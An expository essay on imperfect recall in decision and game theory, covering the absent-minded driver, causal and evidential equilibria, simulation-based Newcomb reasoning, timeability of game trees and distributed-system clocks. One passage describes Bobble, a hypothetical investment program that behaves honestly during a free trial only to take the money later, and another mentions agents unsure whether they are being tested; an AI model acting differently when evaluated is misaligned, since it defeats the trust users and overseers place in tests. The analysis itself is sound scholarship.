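They also devised a test in which a program in the car continues with probability 2/3 at each exit. At an exit, the driver may keep this program or replace it, for the rest of the trip, with one that continues with some other probability, say 1/3. They thought that a rational driver would keep his own program whatever the alternative, but switching to 1/3 has the higher expected utility, 9/5 against 8/5. However, the offer changes the problem. A driver who replaces the program at the first exit does not face the question at the second, so he has some control over his later behaviour that he lacked before. A driver planning in the bar would do best to accept the replacement a quarter of the time at each exit, which raises his expected payoff from 4/3 to 11/8. His wish to replace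 the program therefore does not show that he was irrational to choose 2/3 when no replacement was available.

### Pairing credences with decision theories

The question about one-off changes is one on which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. A causal theorist holds the other exit fixed because the present act doesn't affect what he did there earlier, and won't affect how he decides there later. An evidential theorist treats the present act as evidence of what he does at the other exit, so a change in *p* here comes with the same change there. Each theory can use either rule for credences, which gives four combinations. For the driver they lead to these policies:

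| | Point rule | Run rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Causal** | *p* = 2/3, worth 1.33 | *p* ≈ 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| **Evidential** | *p* ≈ 0.53, worth 1.28 | *p* = 2/3, worth 1.33 |

In the causal row, *p* is the probability at which exiting and continuing are equally good. In the evidential row, it is the probability the driver would most like to learn he uses, with his credences about the exits adjusted to match. Under the run rule, the evidential driver weights each run's payoff by that run's probability, so he maximises 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did in the bar. Under the point rule, he maximises (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which counts a run's payoff twice if the run reaches both exits, although he receives it only once.

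The causal driver has to count a run with two visits twice. At each visit he considers only what that one act contributes, so counting the run once would leave one of the two contributions out of the sum.

The pattern holds well beyond this case. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) define an equilibrium for each of the successful pairings. In a causal equilibrium, the agent uses the point rule, which they call generalized thirding, and cannot gain by changing its act on a single visit to any information set while following the policy at all other times. In an evidential equilibrium, the agent uses a run rule, generalized double halving, and cannot gain by changing how it acts on every visit to any one information set without changing the rest of the policy.

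Calculus explains why the causal pairing works. If the driver continues with probability *c* and exits with probability *e*, his policy is worth 4*ce* + *c*². When *c* and *e* are treated as separate variables, the rate of change of this value is 4*e* + 2*c* with respect to *c* and 4*c* with respect to *e*. At *c* = 2/3 and *e* = 1/3, both rates equal 8/3. Dividing by the expected number of exits he visits, 5/3, gives 8/5, the value he attached to each act at the exit. In general, the causal value of an act under the point rule is the rate at which the whole policy's value rises with the probability of that act, divided by the expected number of visits. An agent at an ex ante optimum can't improve its policy by shifting a little probability from one act to another, so it can't gain by a single deviation either.

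Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy is a causal equilibrium. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) credits Oesterheld and Conitzer with the full ordering: every ex ante optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium. Neither converse holds.

The causal result requires that the agent can randomise. Without a coin or something like it, the driver has no causal equilibrium, because he would rather exit if he expects to continue, and would rather continue if he expects to exit. The evidential driver compares a payoff of 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting, and continues. The causal result also requires information sets that do not overlap. They would overlap if, for example, an agent knew where it was at the first exit but could not tell at the second which exit it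 had reached. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a case where the sets are not separate and the best plan is no longer stable when the agent acts.

A similar pairing appeared in the debate about Dutch books. According to *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer 2019), Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books in a certain class of settings. The evidential result is less secure. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) describes a variant in which evidential theorists lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. It works only if Beauty's act is evidence about what she does at wakings where her information is different but symmetrical, such as seeing one colour instead of another. An evidential theorist could deny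 that, though it would be strange for an act to be evidence about an identical waking but not about a symmetrical one. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives further support to the causal pairing by showing that, in games where the payoffs from separate wakings add up, causal thirders maximise their expected total as judged in advance, while halfers sometimes don't.

### Equilibria that nobody would plan

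An agent can be in equilibrium and still do badly. In an example with the same structure as one of Piccione and Rubinstein's, an agent chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again. Two rights pay 2, two lefts pay 1, and a mismatch pays 0. If the agent's policy is to go left both times, changing either choice alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The two choices belong to different information sets, so the policy is an equilibrium under both pairings, even though going right twice would pay double.

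Now suppose the two choices feel the same, so they belong to one information set. An evidential agent goes right, because it treats going right this time as a sign that it goes right both times. A causal agent can keep going left. It can even be in equilibrium at the worst policy. If it goes right with probability *p* each time, the policy is worth 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lowest at *p* = 1/3, where it is worth 2/3. At that point, going right this time has expected value 2 × 1/3 and going left has expected value 1 × 2/3, so the agent sees no gain from favoring either. This happens because a causal agent using the point rule checks only the slope of the policy's value, which is zero at this minimum just as it would be at the top of a smooth curve.

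So the theorem guarantees only that an agent that has already found the best policy can stay with it without contradicting its own reasoning. The agent may still fail to find that policy by reasoning at the moment of choice.

### When the other chooser may be a prediction

The other decision in the driver's case is his own, while in Newcomb's problem it is a predictor's, and causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. But a predictor might work by simulating the agent. If the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, it is in much the same position as the driver, with one choice made inside the predictor and one outside.

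Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this idea extends. Suppose the agent has credence 1/2 that it is the simulation. If it is, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking only that box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

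and a causal theorist who cares about what the original receives should take one box.

If the predictor is less reliable, the agent needs a rule for assigning credences. Suppose the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, so that one-boxing is worth $750,000 in advance and two-boxing $251,000. We can model this predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. After tails, it simulates the agent and predicts whatever the simulation chooses. The agent then chooses once after heads and twice after tails, just as Beauty wakes once or twice. Under the point rule, the agent's credence that it is the simulation is 1/3, and one-boxing is better by $332,667. Under the run rule, that credence is 1/4, and one-boxing is still better.

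To illustrate more complicated kinds of dependence, Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora faces the choice twice, with her memory erased in between. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − 4/3 *p*³. This curve flattens at both ends because Theodora is the more indecisive twin. Dorothea can reproduce it exactly by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of her each time, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. Since Theodora chooses twice, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

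This works only if someone could produce the dependence by sampling the agent's choice a fixed number of times and acting on the count, so the dependence must be a polynomial of a particular kind. A square root doesn't qualify. If the dependence is merely continuous, Cooper and colleagues prove that a sequence of simulation models can approximate it, and that the best policies in these models approach those of the real problem. If it is differentiable, they can choose simulations that match it near the agent's actual policy, or assign the self-locating credences directly without any simulations. In both cases, causal theory accepts every ex ante optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues also need the choices at different times to be independent once the policies are fixed. For some dependences that jump between values, no reasonable assignment of self-locating credences works.

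The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that anyone should have these credences. A predictor that studies a questionnaire contains nothing that has the experience of looking at two boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, because only behaviour or function should determine what counts as oneself. Someone who rejects that view will find it odd that the shape of a curve makes Dorothea six-sevenths confident that she is a simulation. The credences then look like a way to make causal theory recommend a policy that the agent already had other reasons to prefer.

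### Why not simply follow the plan?

The driver could remember what he decided in the bar, or work it out again, and do it. Wei Dai made this case in a 2009 post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and asked why Aumann and his co-authors had used a separate standard for the moment of action. Their standard is more complicated, policies that are not optimal can satisfy it, and without randomisation no policy satisfies it in this example. Under Dai's alternative, updateless decision theory, the agent chooses the policy that is best in advance and carries it out, without asking how likely it is that this is the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein, despite their doubts about the paradox, also thought that committing to the ex ante optimal policy was obviously the right rule of behaviour.

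This seems correct for the driver, who loses nothing by it and avoids the bad equilibria. The objections concern agents in more complicated situations.

It isn't always obvious which moment counts as "in advance". Cooper and colleagues note that if Newcomb's predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist planning at any later time would still choose two boxes. Recovering one-boxing requires either imagining a planning stage before birth or judging policies evidentially, as Cooper and colleagues do. Planning also depends on assumptions about what the agent will be able to pass on to itself later. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an army officer who can see the enemy but can't describe its position to the artillery. If he can still send the order to fire, it is better to leave the decision to him than to settle everything beforehand.

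Conitzer raises a more troubling case against functional decision theory, which is related to Dai's theory and generally has agents act as they would have committed themselves to act. A perfect predictor pays $100 to anyone it believes would do something disastrous for everyone, including themselves, if not paid. An agent learns about this only after the predictor has decided not to pay. According to Conitzer, under the theory the agent should still cause the disaster, because a policy of doing so would have earned the money. A defender can reply that a perfect predictor would have paid such an agent, so the situation never arises. But if the predictor were slightly fallible, the situation would sometimes arise, and the agent would then have to cause a disaster for a payment it can no longer get.

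An agent also has a practical reason to keep beliefs about its position. Dai conceded in the discussion of the post that a theory that never uses the probability of being at the first exit is unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. Conitzer adds that in complicated environments it helps enormously to form beliefs first and then decide what to do about them. An agent that can't work out its whole policy in advance has to do something like this.

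### How hard is the best policy to find?

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a single agent with perfect recall can compute its best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Imperfect recall makes the task much harder. Each complete history contributes its payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the acts along the way, so the value of a policy is a polynomial in those probabilities, such as 4*ce* + *c*² for the driver. Repeated visits to one information set raise the powers in the polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, for any polynomial there is a decision problem whose policies have exactly the polynomial's values.

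Finding an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard because maximising polynomials is hard in general. An efficient method for finding such a policy would therefore yield efficient methods for many other problems that seem to have none. The problem remains NP-hard when the agent has only one information set and the decision tree is three moves deep. It is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, for trees four moves deep with two actions in each information set.

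An equilibrium is a natural substitute for the best policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves several new results for single agents and lists them beside earlier ones. At a causal equilibrium, no small change in the probabilities improves the policy to first order. An algorithm can therefore look for one by repeatedly making small improvements, and it can get moderately close in polynomial time. An algorithm can also get moderately close to an evidential equilibrium in polynomial time if the number of actions in each information set is bounded. Without that bound, an evidential equilibrium can be as hard to find as the best policy, and in a problem with only one information set, it is the best policy.

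*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this works in practice on 61 problems of three types. In the first type, an agent cannot tell whether it is acting in the real world or in a simulation used to test it. In the second, a system has to identify members of a group while forgetting private information, as a medical program might look for blood donors and delete the records of everyone it rejects. The remaining problems are random decision trees.

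Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished only on tiny problems. The researchers then compared methods for finding causal equilibria. Their baseline was projected gradient descent, which steps in the direction of steepest improvement and then adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1. They compared it and two of its variants with regret matching, a technique from poker programs. Regret matching has no step size to tune. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have scored than the policy in use, and it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

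Regret matching was consistently faster, typically by many orders of magnitude, and it found policies at least as good as those from gradient descent and often better. The researchers had no theoretical reason to expect this, since the method had succeeded mainly in two-player zero-sum games, which are fundamentally easier. Its policies are still only equilibria, which may not be optimal, and on the larger problems Gurobi provides no confirmed optimum to compare them with.

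### When a better memory makes things worse

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the best payoff an agent can achieve with perfect recall divided by the best it can achieve without it. If the driver could remember passing an exit, he would always get home and receive 4 instead of 4/3, so his value of recall is 3. Perfect recall restores only information that the agent once had. In one of their examples, the best policy is worth 2/3 with imperfect recall and 3/2 with perfect recall. It would be worth 2 if the agent also learned the result of a chance event it never observed, but they don't count that gain in the value of recall. The ratio has no upper limit in general, and computing it is NP-hard.

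A single agent can always ignore what it remembers, so a better memory cannot lower the value of its best policy, but it can when there are other players. Berker and colleagues imagine Alice, who is considering an investment program called Bobble. Bobble gets access to her money only after a free trial, during which cheating would gain it nothing and end the game. If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, its best policy is to behave honestly throughout, and Alice can trust it. With perfect recall, it would behave honestly during the trial and then take the money. Alice knows this and declines to invest, so both are worse off.

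A game with forgetful players can also have no equilibrium. In an example from the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her earlier choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way. If she is equally likely to choose either side each time, her choices often differ, and she would do better to always choose the same side.

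*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) applies these ideas to negotiation. A proposer makes one offer per round until a deadline, and a respondent accepts or rejects it. There are two possible deals, and each party prefers a different one. If they don't agree, both get nothing. With perfect recall, the respondent would accept either deal in the last round, so the proposer would insist on her preferred deal and get it immediately. Wittbrodt's respondent doesn't know which round it is. He forms his credences by the point rule and, like Aumann's driver, holds his behaviour in other rounds fixed when he decides.

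Suppose there are two rounds, neither party minds waiting, and each deal is worth 2 to the party who prefers it and 1 to the other. In one equilibrium, the proposer always makes her preferred offer and the respondent always accepts, as before. In another, she always offers his preferred deal because he would reject hers. This second equilibrium requires that, if he did receive her preferred offer, he would believe it was probably still the first round.

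In the third equilibrium, both parties randomise. The proposer always offers her preferred deal in the first round, and in the second she switches to the respondent's preferred deal with probability 1/2. He accepts her preferred deal with probability 1/2. When he receives that offer, he is four times as likely to be in the first round as the second, because he receives it again only if he rejected it and she repeats it, each with probability 1/2. Rejecting is worth 5/4 in the first round and 0 in the second, so its expected value is 4/5 × 5/4 = 1, the same as accepting. They agree in the first round with probability 1/2 and in the second with probability 3/8, and negotiations fail with probability 1/8.

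The respondent expects 9/8 from this equilibrium, compared with 1 if he had a clock. He gains because he can credibly refuse a final offer when he doesn't know that it is final. Wittbrodt also proves that the respondent behaves exactly like someone who chose a single acceptance probability in advance and applied it in every round. This is the agreement between planning and acting that Aumann and his colleagues claimed for the driver. The effect doesn't require literal forgetfulness, since a committee can know the date but have instructions that list the proposals it may accept without mentioning how many rounds are left. The effect is weaker when the parties can split the gains with side payments. In that case, they agree at once if they are impatient and ignore the history of offers.

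## What does a clock reveal that a model says the agent does not know?

Wittbrodt's respondent could hold out for a better deal because he did not know which round it was, and a calendar would have removed that advantage. A modeler can create this ignorance simply by placing several moments in one information set. It can be much harder to keep real players that ignorant, because they can observe when their turn comes.

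Game theorists usually represent such situations as game trees, also known as extensive-form games. Each node is a point where a player or chance moves, and each branch is a possible move. In *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*, Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2018) asked which of these trees people with a sense of time could play. Trees with forgetful players were already suspect, but the paper showed that some trees with perfect recall could not be played by such people either.

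### Who was first?

Their example needs two players, say Ann and Beth. A referee tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he questions Ann and then Beth, and if it lands tails, Beth and then Ann. He asks each player "Are you the first?", and a correct answer pays 1. Neither player forgets anything. The tree puts Ann's two possible turns in one information set and Beth's two in another, so each should be right half the time whatever she says.

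Suppose the referee tosses the coin at time 0 and asks his questions at times 1 and 2. If the players know this plan, each can tell the answer from her watch and both always win, so this is no longer the game shown in the tree.

No other fixed timetable works either. To keep a clock from revealing how the coin landed, the referee has to question Ann at the same time whether it lands heads or tails, and do the same for Beth. But the referee also has to question Ann first if the coin lands heads and Beth first if it lands tails.

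Even if he randomizes the timetable, the time must reveal something if successive moves are at least one unit apart. For it to reveal nothing, Ann's question must have the same probability of coming at any given time after heads as after tails, so its average time, *a*, must be the same in both cases. So must Beth's average time, *b*. But heads requires *a* + 1 ≤ *b* and tails requires *b* + 1 ≤ *a*, which cannot both be true.

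But the referee can come close. He picks a whole number *i* at random from 1 to *N* − 1 and questions one player at time *i* and the other at time *i* + 1. A player questioned at time 1 knows that she is first, and a player questioned at time *N* knows that she is second. At any time in between, the two possibilities are equally likely, so she learns nothing from the clock. Neither player learns anything if *i* is from 2 to *N* − 2, which has probability (*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1). That is about 78 per cent (7/9) for *N* = 10 and about 98 per cent (97/99) for *N* = 100.

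Each player learns her position with probability 1/(*N* − 1) and otherwise has to guess. Her chance of answering correctly is therefore 5/9 when *N* is 10 and 50/99 when *N* is 100, whereas the tree implies that it is 1/2.

### Exact and approximate timing

A fixed timing gives every node a time at least one unit later than the node before it. It is exact if all the nodes in each information set have the same time. A random timing is a lottery over fixed timings, and it may reveal a little about which node in an information set the player has reached. To measure how much, Jakobsen and colleagues take the times of all the player's own turns up to and including the present one. They compare the probabilities of these times at two nodes in the same information set, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two nodes in the probability of any event. If this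 distance is at most ε for every such pair of nodes, the timing is an ε-timing. A game is approximately timeable if it has an ε-timing for every ε above zero.

For the random start, the two distributions differ only at times 1 and *N*, so the distance is 1/(*N* − 1). The referee cannot make this distance smaller in the same period. The inequalities for heads and tails imply that at least one player's average time differs by one unit or more between her two nodes. Two distributions on a range of length *N* − 1 whose averages differ by that much must have a distance of at least 1/(*N* − 1).

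If a tree has an exact random timing, it also has an exact fixed one, because we can replace each node's random time with its average. The same test therefore works for both. We merge each information set into a single dot, draw an arrow between two dots wherever a move leads from the first to the second, and look for a cycle. If there is none, we can number the dots so that every arrow leads to a higher number, and use those numbers as the times. The test takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

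In the who-was-first game, arrows run from the coin to Ann and to Beth, from Ann to Beth because Ann plays first after heads, and from Beth to Ann because Beth plays first after tails. The last two form a cycle, so the game fails. Suppose instead that Ann plays only after heads, before Beth, while Beth plays in either case without knowing whether Ann has played. The arrow from Beth to Ann disappears and the game passes. At time 1 the referee questions Ann after heads and does nothing after tails, and at time 2 he questions Beth.

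Longer cycles are harder to spot. Luckraz and Pansera (2022), in *A Note on the Concept of Time in Extensive Games*, apply a version of the test to a two-player game with perfect recall from Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges. The game has four information sets, which belong to the players alternately. Each set precedes the next, and the last precedes the first. No two of them precede each other directly, so comparing them in pairs would miss the cycle. Luckraz (2026), in *Time Structure in Infinite Extensive Games*, extends the theory to infinite trees and continuous time, but uses a looser test that first merges any two sets that precede each other and then looks for cycles. The who-was-first game passes this test, but only because Ann's set and Beth's set get the same time, even though the referee has to question Ann and Beth one after the other.

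Timeability and perfect recall are separate conditions. The absent-minded driver's single information set leads back to itself, so he fails the test for timeability, but an agent who chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again passes it. Ritzberger's *Recall in extensive form games* shows that perfect recall requires each player's own information sets to be ordered and each player to remember what they knew and did. A lone agent with perfect recall therefore always passes, and in games with perfect recall a cycle can arise only when different players' orders conflict, as Ann's and Beth's do.

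### How much is the clock worth?

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player has at most *m* turns in any play of the game. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that under an ε-timing, she can gain at most *m*ε on average by using her clock.

In the proof, the player imitates a clock-watcher without looking at a clock. At each turn she draws a set of times from the distribution for one fixed node in her information set, and does what the clock-watcher would do on seeing them. The real times at whichever node she has reached follow nearly the same distribution, so she loses at most ε at each turn by imitating. Any Nash equilibrium of the original tree, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is therefore still an equilibrium to within *m*ε when the players have clocks.

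The bound is nearly tight. In another of their games, chance picks a number from 1 to *k* in each of *m* rounds. The player may guess the number, which ends the game, or pass and be told it, but she must guess in the last round. In each round, with probability ε, the referee's question comes late, and the length of the delay equals the number. She passes until a delay reveals the number, then guesses it. With ten rounds, a hundred numbers and ε = 0.01, she wins about 10.5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The theorem allows a gain of 10 percentage points, and she gets about 9.5.

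### Why some games take so long

Every game tree has an ε-timing for every ε above zero. When each player has one turn, as in the who-was-first game, the referee only needs to blur the time of that turn, and about 1/ε units of time are enough. A player with two turns also sees the gap between them, which is much harder to hide.

Suppose three players draw lots for three roles and never learn which they have. The "outer" player takes the first and last of six turns. Between them, the "early" player takes two turns in a row, and then the "late" player does the same. Each player knows only how many turns she has had. Call the time between a player's two turns her gap. The outer player's gap contains both of the others, so if theirs are 4 and 16 units, hers is at least 20. The base-2 logarithm of her gap is always at least 1 more than the average of the logarithms of the other two, because the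 sum of two positive numbers is at least twice their geometric mean.

The average logarithm of the outer gap must then exceed that of at least one other gap by 1 or more. To hide this difference to within ε, the logarithms must vary over a range of at least 1/ε, just as the times did for Ann and Beth, so the gaps vary by a factor of at least 2^(1/ε). Jakobsen and colleagues allow turns to slip slightly out of place, which reduces the difference in logarithms to 1/2 and the bound to 2^(1/(2ε)). For ε = 0.01, that is still 2⁵⁰ units. If each unit is one second, the referee needs a period of about 36 million years.

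With three turns, a player can also compare the two gaps between them, and hiding the ratio of those gaps requires another exponential. The referee can schedule any longer game by using random times that work for a shorter one as exponents, so that each new gap is a random number up to 2 to the power of an old time. Jakobsen's *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) shows that this method is close to the best possible if the referee has to disguise every selection from *n* times. The period must then be a tower of *n* − 2 twos, each the exponent of the one below, with a multiple of 1/ε at the top.

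Particular games can be nearly as demanding. For every *r* there is a game with 16*r* + 3 players, each with at most 3*r* turns, that needs a tower of *r* twos with 1/ε at the top once ε is small enough. With two twos and 10 at the top, the tower is already 2¹⁰²⁴. These games are artificial because their players only notice the time. Jakobsen and colleagues leave open whether natural families of games are easier.

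### Players with bad clocks

Real players have imperfect clocks, and a referee might make them worse. Suppose he can make an interval of length *t* feel like anything between *t*/*c* and *ct*. For any fixed *c*, some games still need a tower of exponentials. The players in these games can compare intervals that differ by far more than the distortion, so they can still tell which is longer. However, building such a game takes many players. The construction uses 539 for *c* = 2 and a tower of one.

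If the distortion can grow without limit as intervals get longer, every game has an exact timing. The referee spaces the moves far apart and makes every player feel the same interval between her own turns, however many moves the others have made in between. She can then learn from her clock only how many turns she has had, which she already knew. In principle, the referee could use relativity to do this by sending players on suitable journeys, since a twin who travels at high speed and returns has aged less than the one who stayed at home. This would work only if the players could not feel acceleration.

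An easier method for Ann and Beth is to hide from them when the game began. Jakobsen and colleagues' definition also covers players who lack this information. Ann and Beth have only one turn each, so if they don't know when the coin fell, neither has an interval to measure, and the who-was-first game becomes exactly playable. The three players with two turns each could still measure the time between their turns.

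### What an information set assumes

A game with an exact timing is synchronous at the players' turns, since they can know the time without learning more than their information sets allow. If no exact timing exists, the information sets describe players who do not know the time, even if the modeller did not intend this. Halpern identified a similar hidden assumption about memory in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997). Suppose a player sees that a coin landed heads and, according to the tree, forgets it before her next choice. If she switches strategy on seeing heads and always knows which strategy she is using, she can work out from her strategy that the coin landed heads.

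Jakobsen and colleagues report that Jörgen Weibull had stated the condition in 2009 lecture notes, under the name "chronologically ordered information sets". He thought games with this property were the natural domain of sequential equilibrium, a popular solution concept that requires each player's plan to be reasonable at every information set, given her beliefs about where in it she is. David Kreps and Garey Ramey had found a game whose only sequential equilibrium makes a player respond to strategies that contradict her own beliefs. Such examples depend on information sets with no chronological order.

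Bonanno (2004), in *A Characterization of von Neumann Games in Terms of Memory*, asked when we can extend a player's information sets from her own turns to all the nodes of the tree, so that at each node she remembers what she knew at earlier ones. This is possible if and only if she remembers in this way at her own turns and all nodes in the same information set come after the same number of moves. Beth's case shows why the second condition is needed. If she goes second, and she noticed Ann's turn and remembers it, she knows that she is second.

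Counting moves is slightly stricter than exact timing. In the version where Ann plays only after heads, Beth's turn comes after two moves if the coin lands heads and after one if it lands tails. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) shows that adding empty moves always fixes this and makes a timeable game at most quadratically larger. The paper proposes a model in which every player observes something at every step, even if only that a step has passed, much like the tick in Bob's local state. This model produces exactly the timeable game trees with perfect recall. The paper notes that letting players miss some steps would arguably be more natural, but avoids this because it complicates the theory.

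Requiring trees to follow chronological order is sound for players with clocks, but Jakobsen and colleagues go further and say that trees without it cannot model any real strategic situation. This is too strong, because their proofs concern players who have a sense of time. They mention that researchers comparing two poker programs can wipe the programs' memories and have them replay the same cards with the seats exchanged, which nobody can do with people. Someone running a program can also deny it access to a clock. A program that counts its own turns and has no other information about time could play the who-was-first game, or the one with six turns, exactly as the tree describes.

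Researchers who compute equilibria now often assume timeability. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) lists it among its regularity conditions. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) cites it when relating its model to game trees, but says its results extend to perfect-recall games without timeability, so the condition seems to be mainly a convenience there.

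### Is a game tree a timetable?

All of this assumes that a node further down the tree comes later. A branch may instead express only that one decision depends on another, as when a chess player can move her queen only if her opponent has not captured it. *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (2020) takes this view of game trees and treats placing the decisions in space and time as a further step.

On this reading, the referee could question Ann and Beth simultaneously in separate rooms, and "first" would only label the side of the coin that favours each of them. Jakobsen and colleagues block this with a variant in which the referee questions the second player only if the first has answered correctly. But even this variant can be played with sealed envelopes. Each player writes down what she would answer, and the referee tosses the coin and works out what each player gets.

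They reject this method because it departs from the natural meaning of the tree and would also let people play games of imperfect recall. The absent-minded driver, for instance, could leave instructions in the bar. Whether that matters depends on what we want the tree for. Envelopes are enough if we want the ex ante optimal policy, but they don't help us work out what Ann should believe when the referee questions her, because with envelopes nobody questions her.

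Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens defended a related view, that rearranging a tree without changing its strategic content does not affect which decisions are correct. Liu (2019), in *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure*, disagrees, and cites theoretical and experimental work in which the order of information sets affects what people choose. Someone who reasons by backward induction assumes that the other players will be rational from now on, whatever they have done so far. If another player's turn is moved from her future to her past, she no longer assumes that the move made there is rational, and her best choice can change. Liu also shows that interchanging moves can make one information set both precede and follow another when none did in the original tree, even though the two trees describe the same information. A failure of chronological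 order therefore sometimes results from how the tree is drawn, and it is worth looking for an equivalent tree before concluding that nobody with a clock could play the game.

Order can also matter when little or no information passes from one player to the next. *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) studies two-player games in which the players are unsure whether one of them will see the other's move. If everyone knows who moves first, the first mover can have an advantage even when the other player may not see her move. A graph that recorded only who learns what would not explain that advantage.

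## Does decision theory need all events in a single order?

Nearly every model so far has put its moments in a numbered sequence or its moves in a tree, even when the agents couldn't observe the numbering. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, argues in *Against Time in Agent Models* that we should do without such an ordering. He objects to state-update models, in which the agent and its environment each have a state that changes at every tick. Such models fail for distributed systems, where many things happen in parallel in different places, and he thinks any agent made of parts is a distributed system.

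In his example, which comes from programming, a database field holds the word "foo". Process 1 changes it to "bar" and then writes "bar" in a cache, which is a second copy for quick access. Process 2 reads the field and then writes whatever it read in the cache. Each process takes its two steps in order, but the two processes' steps can interleave in any way, so there are six possible sequences. In five of them, the cache ends up matching the database. In the sixth, process 2 reads "foo", process 1 makes both of its changes, and process 2 then writes "foo" in the cache, although the database now holds "bar".

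Wentworth needs only three of these steps to prove that no single timeline fits. Process 2's read may come before or after process 1's first step, so a timeline would have to give them the same time. The read may also come before or after process 1's second step, so those two would have to share a time as well. Process 1's two steps would then be simultaneous, but the second always follows the first.

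The proof is valid, but it rules out less than it seems to. Each time these programs run, we can suppose that their four steps happen in some sequence, and a list of all six possible sequences describes the system adequately. Halpern's sets of runs work this way. A single timeline cannot show which orderings hold every time. A partial order can, and it is much shorter than a list of sequences, which would have 184,756 entries for two processes with ten steps each.

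Wentworth therefore represents the agent and its environment as one directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a local computation, and arrows run to it from the computations whose results it uses. The agent is part of this graph. Its boundary is roughly a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two, though Wentworth says this isn't quite right.

### What happened before what

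The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), had already made the same three-event argument and defined the partial order exactly. One event happened before another if both belong to the same process and the first comes earlier in it, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In effect, one event happened before another if it could have influenced the other. Lamport's order is similar to the one in special relativity, except that it counts only messages that were actually sent rather than all that could have been.

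Processes can track this order with counters instead of clocks. In Lamport's scheme, each process increases its counter between events and stamps every message with the current number. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the stamp. If one event happened before another, it therefore has the lower number. Sorting all events by number, and breaking ties by a fixed ranking of the processes, gives a total order. Different counters produce different total orders, and only the partial order is a fact about the events themselves. An arbitrary total order can still be useful. For example, computers that share a printer can agree on whose turn it is without a central scheduler if they all sort the requests in the same way.

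An event with a lower number did not necessarily happen before one with a higher number. Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. *The meaning of "time" in a distributed system* (Anderson, 2007) traces them to work by Friedemann Mattern in 1989. Each process keeps a list with one counter for every process, and adds 1 to its own counter at each of its events. Each message carries the sender's list. The receiver compares that list with its own, keeps the larger number in each position, and then adds 1 to its own counter.

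Suppose again that Ann makes tea and posts a letter to Ben, who waters his plants and then reads the letter.

| Event | Lamport's counter | Vector clock (Ann, Ben) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann makes tea | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Ann posts the letter | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Ben waters his plants | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ben reads the letter | 3 | (2, 2) |

One event happened before another exactly when its list is no larger in any position and smaller in at least one. The tea, at (1, 0), happened before the reading, at (2, 2). The posting and the watering, at (2, 0) and (0, 1), are concurrent because each list is larger in one position. A reader might infer from their Lamport counters, 2 and 1, that the watering came first. Ben's list is a local clock, and he can also learn from it that two of Ann's actions could have influenced him by now, but not what time either one happened.

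The resulting order can be wrong if the list of events is incomplete. Lamport imagines someone who submits a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who submits a second request on a different computer. The second request can get the lower number because the telephone call isn't an event in the system. A model of agents could misorder events in the same way if it left out a channel through which the agents learn about each other.

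### Choosing in parallel

In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth considers two friends who want to watch a film. One checks Netflix, and the other, not knowing this, checks it too. A single reasoner with one store of knowledge would not check twice, but the friends may be acting sensibly if comparing notes takes longer than checking. Wentworth's standard is that each action should maximise expected utility given the information available to that action and expectations about what the others will do.

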